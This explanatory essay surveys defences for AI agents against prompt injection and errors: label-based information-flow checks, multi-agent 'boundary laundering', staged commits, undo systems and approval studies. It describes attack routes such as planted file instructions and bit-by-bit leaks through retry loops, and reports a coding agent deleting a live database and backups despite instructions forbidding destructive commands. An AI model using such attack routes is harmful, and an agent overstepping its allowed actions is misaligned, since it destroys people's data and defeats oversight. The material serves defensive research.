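Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. Without any checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. A defence that asks the model to set aside unneeded tools at the start reduced the number to 20. With the label checks, no attack succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES.

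The zero is largely a result of how the test was set up. The researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels were guaranteed to be right. They also excluded a few cases that AgentDojo had counted as successes, such as attacks that changed the wording of a text but not which calls the agent made. The policies were not meant to stop those attacks, but a firm might still mind a falsified summary.

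The costs are more informative. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data recovered part of the loss in every area except travel. The basic agent lost nothing there because many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context. GPT-4o also often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

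Some of the failures are intended, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. The researchers left out the limited answers because few AgentDojo tasks seemed to need them, so the test does not show how much those answers would help.

### Counting how often a person has to step in

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, object to the way such comparisons are usually made in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (February 2026). Researchers stop the protected agent at every call that fails a check, but let the unprotected agent make any call, as if a person had approved it. In practice, products such as GitHub Copilot prompt the user before most consequential calls. The researchers therefore count the human interventions that each agent would need.

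Let τᵢ be an agent's run on task i, and v(τᵢ) the number of calls in it that fail the policy check and so need a person. With n tasks,

- HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the completed tasks
- TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". Suppose an agent gets three tasks. It completes one unaided, completes another after two approvals and fails the third. Its HITL load is 2, its TCR@0 is 1/3 and its TCR@2 is 2/3. Published results are usually TCR@0 for protected agents and TCR@∞ for unprotected agents.

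Kolluri and colleagues also built an agent, PRUDENTIA, on top of FIDES. FIDES's model doesn't receive the policies and may open a variable unnecessarily, which taints the context. PRUDENTIA's model receives each tool's policy and the current label of its context, and it must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse data, as in step 7 above. If a harmless but untrusted email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving ten separate approvals. The researchers did not include a similar general permission to disclose secret data, because whether disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

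These are the AgentDojo results with o3-mini.

| Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, a person approves every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

By this count, label checks help an agent work alone. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many interventions as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The HITL load covers only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing more often, but a 2.5-point difference in completion is too small to explain the drop in interventions.

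The comparison is fair for firms that would otherwise require approval for every consequential call. Other users, including some in Zhong and colleagues' reports of damaged files, run agents with approval switched off. Compared with those agents, the protected agent completes up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, according to Kolluri and colleagues. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that a label check can replace a person only as a defence against attacks. It won't catch a model that misreads a genuine invoice. But with fewer prompts, people may read the remaining ones more carefully.

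PRUDENTIA did best on WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks on imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted the basic agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and site. PRUDENTIA resisted every attack and needed no interventions. But the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which doesn't require reading what strangers wrote.

### What a skipped branch can reveal

FIDES tracks the data that goes into a call. It does not track information that leaks through the decision to make the call. Suppose the assistant runs this program, in which the competitor's price is secret and Harrow Paper receives the email:

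```python
ask = True
if rival_price >= 1200:
    ask = False
if ask:
    send_reply("Can you lower your price?")
```

If the competitor charges €1,300, the second assignment runs. The host labels `ask` secret, because its value now depends on a secret condition, and no email goes out. If the competitor charges €1,100, the program skips that assignment, so `ask` keeps its public label from the first line, the check passes and the email goes out. The email's text contains nothing secret, but if Harrow Paper knows how the assistant works, it can infer from the email's arrival that a competitor charges less than €1,200.

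Two definitions separate these kinds of leak. Write d =ᴸ d′ if two states of the firm's data differ only in secret parts. Let g be the combined effect of the steps that a particular run took. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if

d =ᴸ d′ ⇒ g(d) =ᴸ g(d′).

Here the steps stay fixed and only the secret data changes. The program passes, because the step it took at €1,100 was to send a fixed sentence, which has the same public effect whatever the price. Noninterference requires more. If P(d) is the result of running the whole program from state d, then

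d =ᴸ d′ ⇒ P(d) =ᴸ P(d′).

The program fails this test because a price of €1,300 produces no email. Explicit secrecy is not enough to meet the earlier requirement that a competitor's prices must not affect the emails to Harrow Paper, because that requirement is a case of noninterference.

Costa and colleagues prove that their algorithm satisfies explicit secrecy, assuming the model always gives the same output for the same input. They chose explicit secrecy over noninterference because they think enforcing noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from doing anything outsiders can observe once it has read a secret.

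### An agent inside a proved language

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) set out to prove noninterference anyway. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A program can copy or clear a conversation and run code that the model has just written. Their theorem, proved with the proof checker Lean, covers every program in the language, including those that a model writes during a run.

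The theorem compares the probabilities of outcomes. Take two starting points that differ only in data an observer may not see, and let μ and ν give the probability of each outcome as that observer sees it. The probabilities may add up to less than one, because a run may never finish or the host may block it. The theorem states that some ω exists with

μ ≤ ω, ν ≤ ω and Σ ω ≤ 1.

If both programs always finish, μ and ν are equal. Otherwise, the distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average of the two programs' probabilities of not finishing. If one program fails to finish 4% of the time and the other always finishes, the distance is at most 0.02.

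The theorem therefore still allows a small leak. LLMbda blocks a run that would change a public conversation because of a secret. Such a rule would stop the example program at `ask = False`, but Harrow Paper could still learn something from the email's absence. This leak reveals at most one bit per run. It becomes serious when an attacker can repeat it, which Garby and colleagues found was possible in CaMeL. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch it takes, as in the example, and its retry loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. A program whose success depends on a secret could run repeatedly and reveal the secret one bit at a time.

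To test the language, the researchers wrote an agent called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori first tries out its program on invented data, where errors can't taint anything, and then runs it on the simulated bank. The test covered 16 tasks, 9 attacks and 3 models, with 3 repetitions of each combination, for a total of 1,296 attacked runs. Attacks succeeded in two runs, both with GPT-5.2 and the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and pay what it said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Because the user's request let the file determine the payment, no label could show that anything was wrong.

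In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed calls that the agent's plan would never contain, so planning before reading would have been enough to stop it. Only the other 47 really tested the labels, and both successful attacks were among them.

Without attacks, Randori completed 75% of the tasks with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 67% with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. The gap between Randori and CaMeL with its policies off is well within the margin of error, since each figure comes from 48 runs. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Part of Randori's advantage comes from endorsement. Without endorsement, its score fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5.

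The model writes these endorsements into its program before it reads any outside data, so a stranger can't request one through that data. But the language doesn't prevent the model from endorsing too much. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the protection of secrets. A mistaken endorsement might let a thief's account number reach the register, but it would not let the competitor's prices reach the thief.

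### What the guarantees assume

Every result so far depends on correct labels. Somebody has to decide that the supplier register is trusted and that the body of an email is not. Some labels are guesses. For example, Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who is allowed to read it, although someone may have forwarded it to others. They also suggest that a system might raise a document's label after a classifier finds no injection in it. This would allow more tasks, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

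A trusted label also doesn't make data true. If a clerk entered a wrong account number in the register last year, the assistant can use it without failing any check. If the bookkeeper's phone call reaches an accomplice of the thief, the endorsement marks a false number as trusted.

FIDES's guarantee depends on tools doing what their definitions state. A tool that secretly sends its arguments elsewhere breaks confidentiality even if the host is careful, and its description, which the model reads as trusted text, could contain instructions. Kolluri and colleagues exclude such tools from the attacks they consider. The guarantee also doesn't cover information that leaks through timing.

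Finally, the host treats the user's request as trusted. If the bookkeeper pastes the thief's email into the conversation and types "please handle this", the host labels the whole text T, and the thief's account number passes the check at step 6. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that users can paste an attacker's text without realising it. A host could reduce this risk by labelling pasted text separately as untrusted.

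### When agents pass data to each other

The same problem appears when one agent acts as another's user. Suppose the firm replaces its assistant with three agents: one that reads mail, one that drafts payments and supplier changes, and a coordinator that instructs both. Each keeps untrusted text away from its own planning model. The mail agent returns a summary of the thief's email. The coordinator stores the summary in a variable without reading it, then inserts it into its instruction to the drafting agent. The drafting agent treats that instruction as its user's request, so it trusts the thief's words.

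Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this boundary laundering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They demonstrated it in October 2026 with three agents that each ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' data on Slack. A planted line in the database made the last agent in the chain also email the data to an outsider, although the other two agents' plans had not changed.

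They also proved that this problem exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can freely include results in their instructions to each other. Some user request will let that data shape another agent's plan, even if each agent is secure on its own.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and variables, which that model can use but not see. The software refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep the record of where their data came from. In the firm's case, the drafting agent would receive the instruction "draft the supplier change described in the variable" and an untrusted variable.

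The researchers adapted AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attacks per model and configuration. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, though the attacks in this benchmark are weaker than those a determined attacker would tailor to the model.

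On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because an agent had fixed its plan before seeing a result that required another step. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of these steps.

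Multi-CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot add a call that isn't in a plan. It doesn't guarantee noninterference, because the data can still determine which branch of a plan runs. The thief's email could cause the drafting agent to write a supplier change if the plan includes one. Like CaMeL, Multi-CaMeL also doesn't track skipped branches. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without policies on the contents of calls, so a firm would have to add a rule that account numbers must come from trusted sources.

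Agents can also exchange data through files instead of messages. In *Kairos*, every place an agent writes to inherits the merged labels of everything the agent has read up to that point. If the mail agent saves a note after opening the thief's email, the note is still untrusted when the drafting agent reads it a week later. Everything else the mail agent writes after opening that email is also untrusted, including a note about an unrelated delivery.

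## Proposing a change, committing it and undoing it

After the phone call to Harrow Paper, the host has stored a draft with a trusted account number, but the supplier register still holds the old one. The model has described the change and can't do anything further with it. The host may test the draft on a copy of the register to check for errors before showing it to the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper accepts the draft, a separate part of the host commits it. Only that part has a password for writing to the register.

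*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way. Agents design experiments on training data for language models and submit each step to the host. The host changes the state only after checking that the agent is allowed to take the step, that the step fits the current stage, and that it is based on the right versions of its inputs. The agents can have a lot of freedom in choosing experiments because no choice takes effect without these checks.

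### Version 17 and version 18

The register gives every supplier's entry a version number and adds one whenever anybody changes the entry. When the model drafts a change, the host adds the number of the version that the model read:

```json
{
  "draft": "D-204",
  "supplier": "Harrow Paper",
  "record_version": 17,
  "field": "bank_account",
  "old_value": "...4471",
  "new_value": "...9026",
  "reason": "email from sales manager, confirmed by phone"
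}
```

The commit is then a single database command:

```sql
UPDATE suppliers
SET bank_account = '...9026', version = 18
WHERE name = 'Harrow Paper' AND version = 17;
```

If the entry is still at version 17, the database writes the new number and the entry moves to version 18. If someone else has already moved it to version 18, the condition matches nothing, the database reports that it changed zero rows, and the host refuses the commit. The assistant then has to read the entry again and make a new proposal.

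Comparing version numbers catches problems that comparing only the old account number would miss. Suppose the bookkeeper confirmed Harrow Paper's new account by calling the phone number in its entry, and a colleague corrects that number as false while the draft is waiting. The old account number hasn't changed, so comparing it would find nothing wrong. The version number covers the whole entry, so the correction changes it and blocks the draft. Correcting only a postal address would also block the draft, and the bookkeeper would then have to review the same change twice.

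The comparison and the write have to happen in one step. If the host read the version first and wrote in a second command, another change could arrive between the two. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, require any system built on their design to check an action and commit it against the same version of the state, or else repeat the check whenever the version has changed. Their proofs do not cover this part, so the programmer must ensure that the system does it correctly.

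### Approving one exact change

Suppose the bookkeeper's screen shows "Update Harrow Paper's bank details", and the bookkeeper clicks "accept". If the assistant has replaced the draft in the meantime and the host commits the latest draft for Harrow Paper, the firm ends up with a change that nobody approved.

To prevent this, the host can freeze the draft and compute a digest, a short code that in practice changes if any character of the draft changes. It stores the approval together with the digest, and just before the commit it computes the digest again. The change runs only if

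digest(draft to be committed) = digest(draft that the bookkeeper approved).

A revised draft has a different digest, so it needs a new approval. The screen also has to show the draft's own fields, because if the bookkeeper reads only the model's summary, the digest ties the approval to a draft the bookkeeper hasn't read.

An approval should not override the other checks. In Nasiri and colleagues' design, a person can authorise a new action after a refusal, but that action must pass the same checks as any other. If the bookkeeper accepts draft D-204 on Monday and the entry moves to version 18 before the commit, the approval does not let the commit go through.

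The host takes the supplier's account from the register when it makes a payment. The bookkeeper might approve the €1,240 payment while the register shows the account ending in 4471. If someone then commits the change of account, the payment would go to the account ending in 9026. The payment draft should therefore include the version of the supplier's entry as well as the invoice number and amount, so that the host refuses the payment if the entry has changed.

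### Sending a payment only once

When the bookkeeper accepts the payment, the host sends an order to the bank. If the connection breaks before the bank replies, the lost-reply problem that Wang described applies, and a simple retry could cost the firm another €1,240.

The remedy is again an identifier, which has to stay the same for every attempt:

```
id = identifier stored with the accepted draft
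write "sending payment id" to the log
repeat:
    send the order to the bank with id
    if a reply arrives: write it to the log and stop
```

The bank keeps a list of the identifiers it has processed. If one arrives a second time, the bank returns the earlier result and moves no money. The host has to store the identifier before the first attempt. Otherwise, if it crashes after sending the order, it might create a new identifier when it restarts, and the bank would treat the retry as a different payment.

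If the bank ignores identifiers, the host should look for the payment in the account's list of transactions, or leave the decision to a person. The identifier also doesn't help if the assistant has drafted the same payment twice, because each draft has its own identifier. The host still needs its earlier check for duplicate drafts.

### Pull requests

Programmers have long used proposals of this kind. In a pull request, a programmer or a coding agent edits a separate copy of a project's files, called a branch, and asks the project's maintainers to commit the change by merging the branch into the main version. The request shows every line the change removes or adds. Automated tests run on the branch, so a failure doesn't affect anyone using the main version.

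If two people have changed the same lines, the second merge stops until someone resolves the conflict. This check is looser than the one on the supplier register, because changes to different lines pass. One programmer might rename a function while another adds a line that uses the old name. Both changes merge without a conflict, but the program no longer works. GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, therefore lets maintainers require a branch to include the latest main version before it merges. They can also have GitHub cancel an approval if someone adds to the branch afterwards, so that the approval covers only code the reviewer read.

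The project keeps its earlier versions, so maintainers can reverse a merge with another change that restores the code. But if the faulty program has already deleted customers' records, reversing the merge doesn't bring the records back.

### GitHub's agentic workflows

GitHub also offers agents that work on a project on a schedule or in response to events, for instance to correct documentation or write tests. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the assumption that such an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent therefore holds no passwords and can only read the project. When it requests a comment or a new issue (an entry in the project's list of problems and tasks), a tool adds the request to a file:

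`{"type": "create_issue", "title": "Payment page fails on older phones", "body": "..."}`

After the agent has finished, a separate job that has permission to write reads the file. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets out what must happen to each request, in this order:

1. Check that it fits the schema.
2. Check that the agent has not exceeded the limit for this type of request, such as three new issues.
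3. Remove dangerous content from the text.
4. Remove links to sites that are not on the project's list, if it has one.
5. Refuse requests that concern other projects, unless the settings allow them.
6. Replace temporary identifiers with real ones.
7. Carry out the request.

Step 6 is necessary because nothing the agent requests is created until the agent has finished. If the agent requests an issue and then refers to it in a comment, it has to use a temporary name, since GitHub hasn't assigned the issue a number yet. In the specification's sample code, the tool returns "success" as soon as it has recorded a request. An agent could take this to mean that the issue exists, and tell the user so, even if the job later rejects the request. The invoice assistant's host avoids this by returning "pending".

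If someone cancels the workflow while the agent is working, the second job doesn't process the unfinished file, and the project stays as it was. Summer Yue had no such safeguard when she ran to her computer to stop OpenClaw, because each of its deletions took effect immediately.

According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, another automatic job looks for prompt injections, leaked secrets and malicious code before any request takes effect. The project can choose whether a finding blocks the requests or only adds a warning. Even if the project chooses warnings, the specification requires the software to drop some requests, such as those to merge a pull request. A request to add code to an existing pull request becomes a new pull request with a warning.

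None of this requires a person. Comments and issues are posted once they pass the automatic checks, although a project can turn on a preview that lists what would happen without doing it. A pull request is only a proposal, so a maintainer still has to merge it unless the workflow is also allowed to merge.

GitHub acknowledges that an agent can stay within every limit and still write something plausible but inappropriate. The limits also apply to each run separately, so if one run may open three issues, two runs can open six. The requests succeed or fail individually, so if one of five fails, the job still attempts the other four. The job can safely repeat a request to add a label, but repeating a request to create an issue creates a second issue.

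### Cordon: committing a whole task at once

Sometimes the harm in a task comes from how its steps combine. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe an agent that investigates a service failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, runs a command to summarise them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message to the team. Each step is normal for this job, but the key may end up in the message.

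They argue that a monitor can miss this however clever it is. The reasoning is the same as Wang's about lost replies, with the monitor in place of the agent. If H is the complete history of a run and π(H) the part of it that the monitor observes, the monitor cannot reliably allow a message after H and stop it after H′ when

π(H) = π(H′).

For example, a filter on outgoing text might receive "Service down since 09:40, restart with code 7F3K". The message is harmless if the code comes from the public manual, but a leak if it comes from the secret part of the log.

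Cordon, which appeared in June 2026, therefore records more of the history and delays the decision. It sits between the agent and its tools and treats all the calls in one task as a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Changes to files go into a shadow copy. The agent also reads from this copy, so it sees its own edits while everyone else still sees the old files. Outgoing messages and requests to other services go into an outbox. For each one, Cordon stores the recipient, the content, the earlier results the content came from, and an identifier for safe retries.

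When the agent has finished, Cordon checks the task as a whole against nine rules. One of them forbids any path from secret data to an unauthorised recipient, even if the agent has summarised or re-encoded the data on the way. Another prevents untrusted input from justifying a change to sensitive files without further validation. An approval covers only one action, one recipient and one period of time. In slightly simplified notation, a task T can commit only if

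valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D).

C stands for the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the policy as they are at that moment, so a permission the user withdrew during the task no longer counts. E is the set of outgoing actions, all of which must still be in the outbox. W and D are the written and deleted files, which Cordon must be able to restore. If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

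Suppose the invoice assistant drafts the change of account and replies to Harrow Paper that the firm has updated its records. At present the reply goes out immediately, even if the bookkeeper later rejects the draft. With an outbox, the host could hold the reply until the change is final. This works less well if the assistant needs an answer from Harrow Paper before it can continue, because Harrow Paper can't answer a message that is still in the outbox.

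A computer can also fail in the middle of a task. Before a commit, Cordon records everything it is about to do. After a restart, what it does next depends on how far the task had got.

| When the failure happened | What Cordon does after the restart |
|---|---|
| before any command ran | cancels the task |
| while commands were running | asks a person to review it, because it can't tell how far they got |
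| during the check | repeats the check |
| during the commit | finishes if the files still match its list, and otherwise restores the old ones |
| after a message may have gone out | does not send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed |

### The test on 45 risky workflows

To test Cordon, Chen and colleagues wrote 45 tasks that each led to a harmful result, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. An agent without protection caused the harm in all 45. Stand-ins for existing types of defence stopped 14 before the commit, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

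In one task, the agent runs a routine helper command that secretly adds a line to the settings for remote logins. You can't tell this from the command's name, but the changed file shows up in the shadow copy. In another task, a clean-up command deletes many files in one folder. A sandbox allows this because the agent has permission to delete files there, but Cordon counts the deletions and finds that they exceed a threshold.

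The perfect score is weak evidence of how Cordon would handle risks its developers did not think of, because they built the tasks themselves and the nine rules also defined what counted as a violation. The figure of 14 is also hard to interpret, because each task tested only one type of defence, while real products use several together. The 45 tasks combine nine types of defence with five types of risk. The test better supports the narrower point that software can detect some harms only by examining the staged changes and their origins together.

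All 45 tasks were harmful, so they don't measure how often Cordon would interrupt harmless work. On selected tasks from two standard benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on one, 100% either way on the other). On the risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when Cordon asked for approval and received it, but fell to 23.6 seconds when approval was denied, because the agent stopped earlier.

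The researchers also compared ways of undoing a failed step, using five prepared failures with three trials each. Cordon left no traces, and the agent could continue in all 15 trials. With Git, the program most programmers use to keep versions of their files, the ordinary commands for restoring files left a median of 73 differences, largely because they ignore files that Git does not track. The agent could not continue in any of those trials. A more thorough clean-up in Git worked in 12 of the 15 trials but failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions.

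Cordon's guarantees cover only operations that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. Cordon cannot control an add-on that bypasses it to contact an outside service. The argument about identical histories therefore also applies to Cordon, which observes only part of what happens.

### Committing in smaller steps

A long task may contain dozens of steps, and discarding all of them because of one mistake is wasteful. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, let an agent for data analysis commit one stage at a time. In each stage, the agent explores the data, runs some code and has the result checked. If the check fails, the system discards the changes, keeps the failed attempt out of the agent's memory and tries again. The design adapts four long-established properties of database transactions: a transaction takes effect completely or not at all, leaves the data valid,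 doesn't interfere with others running at the same time, and survives a crash once committed.

The check here is much softer than Cordon's rules. It combines error messages, a model's comments on the result, and a measure of the model's confidence in its own decision. If the decision consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each, the confidence is

c = exp( (1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ) ).

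The system computes c twice, with and without the exploration's evidence in the conversation. If the two values are nearly the same, the evidence made little difference to the decision, and the agent has to try again.

This scored 10.6% better than existing agents, including Claude Code, on the researchers' benchmarks, so it may well catch careless analysis. But it would offer little protection against the email about Harrow Paper's account, because the email is evidence for the new number, and a model that has read it will be more confident in writing that number into the register.

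### Reversing changes that have already happened

Cordon can cancel an outgoing action only while it is still in the outbox. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent's changes take effect at once and keeps what it needs to reverse them. It can save the agent's files and running programs between any two tool calls. It usually can't copy a database on another computer, so it keeps a list of actions that would undo each change to the database.

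Suppose the assistant could write to the supplier register and issued a command to change Harrow Paper's account. Planarian would expand that command into three. The first saves the old entry, the second makes the change, and the third records which entries were affected. The database runs all three as a single transaction, so it can't make the change without saving the old entry. To undo the change, Planarian writes the old entry back.

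Planarian undoes multiple changes in reverse order, starting with the most recent. If the assistant changed the account from 4471 to 9026 and then to 3350, Planarian first restores 9026 and then 4471. Undoing the changes in their original order would restore 4471 and then 9026, leaving the wrong number in the register.

The model's conversation still contains the calls that Planarian has reversed, so Planarian adds a note about the restored state and the failed attempt. Without the note, the model might act as if the register still held the new number, or repeat the mistake.

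Planarian rejects any request that it has no way to reverse before running it. This limits what an agent can do, but everything it does can be undone. The prototype reverses only database commands, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague had corrected the phone number in Harrow Paper's entry after the assistant's change, writing the old entry back would erase the correction. An undo in a shared register therefore needs a version check, like any other change.

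In Guo and colleagues' tests, saving and restoring added 1–3% to the time taken to administer computers and databases. In another of their tests, an agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as high when it could return to saved positions. Finding better solutions in this way has little to do with safety, but it gives developers a reason to build in an undo function.

### What nobody can take back

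Restoring a file undoes a change as though it had never happened, but a payment can only be compensated for, by a new action that makes up for the old one. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem applied this idea to what they called a saga, a long transaction made up of short steps that commit one by one. Each step has a compensating step to run if a later one fails.

| Mistake | While it is still a draft | After the commit |
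|---|---|---|
| wrong account in the register | delete the draft | write the old number back, if nobody has changed the entry since |
| payment to a thief | delete the draft | ask the bank to recall the money, which may already be gone |
| email with confidential prices | delete it from the outbox | ask the recipient to ignore it |

Even the mistake in the first row can become permanent if the firm pays an invoice while the wrong account is in the register, because correcting the entry does not bring the money back. A bookkeeper who has time for only a few careful reviews a day should review payments and changes of account. Mistakes in internal notes can wait, since the firm can restore those later.

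Researchers have paid little attention to undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, and only 27 offered any form of rollback. The 27 include systems that only revert the agent's own memory or an unfinished task. Even fewer can reverse something that has already happened outside the agent, such as a payment. The survey covers research papers and isn't exhaustive, so commercial products may do better or worse.

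### A deleted database and its backups

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its main database in April 2026. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted the database in about nine seconds and that the resulting chaos lasted 30 hours. The account comes from a post by the company's founder, Jeremy Crane.

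The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a password or key did not match. To fix the problem, it deleted a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway that held the live customer database and its backups. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

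TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model's decision. Railway's interface let a single call delete a volume and all its backups without asking for confirmation. The access tokens also had such broad permissions that an agent working in the test environment could reach the real one. Leib reports that the data has since been restored.

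A token limited to the test environment would have stopped the call regardless of what the agent decided. If the agent had needed wider access, the host could have kept the token and turned every deletion into a proposal for a person to approve. The proposal would have had to show that the volume contained the live database and its backups, because someone who saw only the volume's identifier might have approved the deletion. A version check would not have helped, because the agent was wrong about what it was deleting and nothing suggests that the volume had changed in the meantime.

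A person watching the agent could hardly have stepped in within nine seconds. In September, another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Railway could have made the mistake reversible by marking the volume as deleted and keeping its contents for a few days. Backups on a separate volume that the agent's token could not access would have survived even an immediate deletion.

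## Approval by people and by automatic reviewers

Railway's interface deleted PocketOS's database without an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one action before it runs. If there had been a prompt, the result would have depended on how carefully somebody read it. The invoice assistant's bad drafts are harmless only if the bookkeeper notices them. The best evidence on how often reviewers notice problems comes from coding agents, whose users may answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day.

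### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, a second model reviews actions that users previously approved themselves. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer releases start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic defends the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), citing an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

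A research firm recruited testers for a coding study in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic's automatic reviewer judged the same commands.

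| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89%. If each command had needed approval from both, the testers would have added only six blocks to the reviewer's 937. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed the same.

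Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The testers had no stake in the code and might have read more carefully if the files had been their own, although people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. The published figures also leave out how many harmless commands each side blocked in this test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These problems could explain part of the gap between 14% and 89%, but probably not all of it. The study is good evidence that people overlook obvious dangers among routine prompts, but it didn't include subtle ones.

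Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker. Among sessions that its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose the mode themselves, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve each step. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer accounts for little of this result, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average when Claude models ran without it.

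### What users do with the prompts they get

Claude Code's users accept 97% of approval prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, the same users reject 39% of the plans. They are evidently willing to refuse when asked what they want. Users may reject a plan only because they would have written it differently, though, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

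Many users have also chosen settings that reduce the number of approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who gave blanket permission to an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off. Without an automatic reviewer, these users would have very little review of what the AI does.

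### How the automatic reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains the design. The host sorts every call into one of three tiers:

1. Operations that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do calls that match a narrow rule written by the user.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can find and reverse them later with version control.
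3. A model reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Auto mode ignores blanket permissions for interpreters. They would otherwise let the commands most capable of damage skip the third tier.

The third tier has two stages. In the first, the model is told to block when in doubt and answers with a single token, yes or no. Most calls pass and run without further delay. If the first answer is to block, the model gets the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 real calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

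| | Harmless calls blocked | Real oversteps missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

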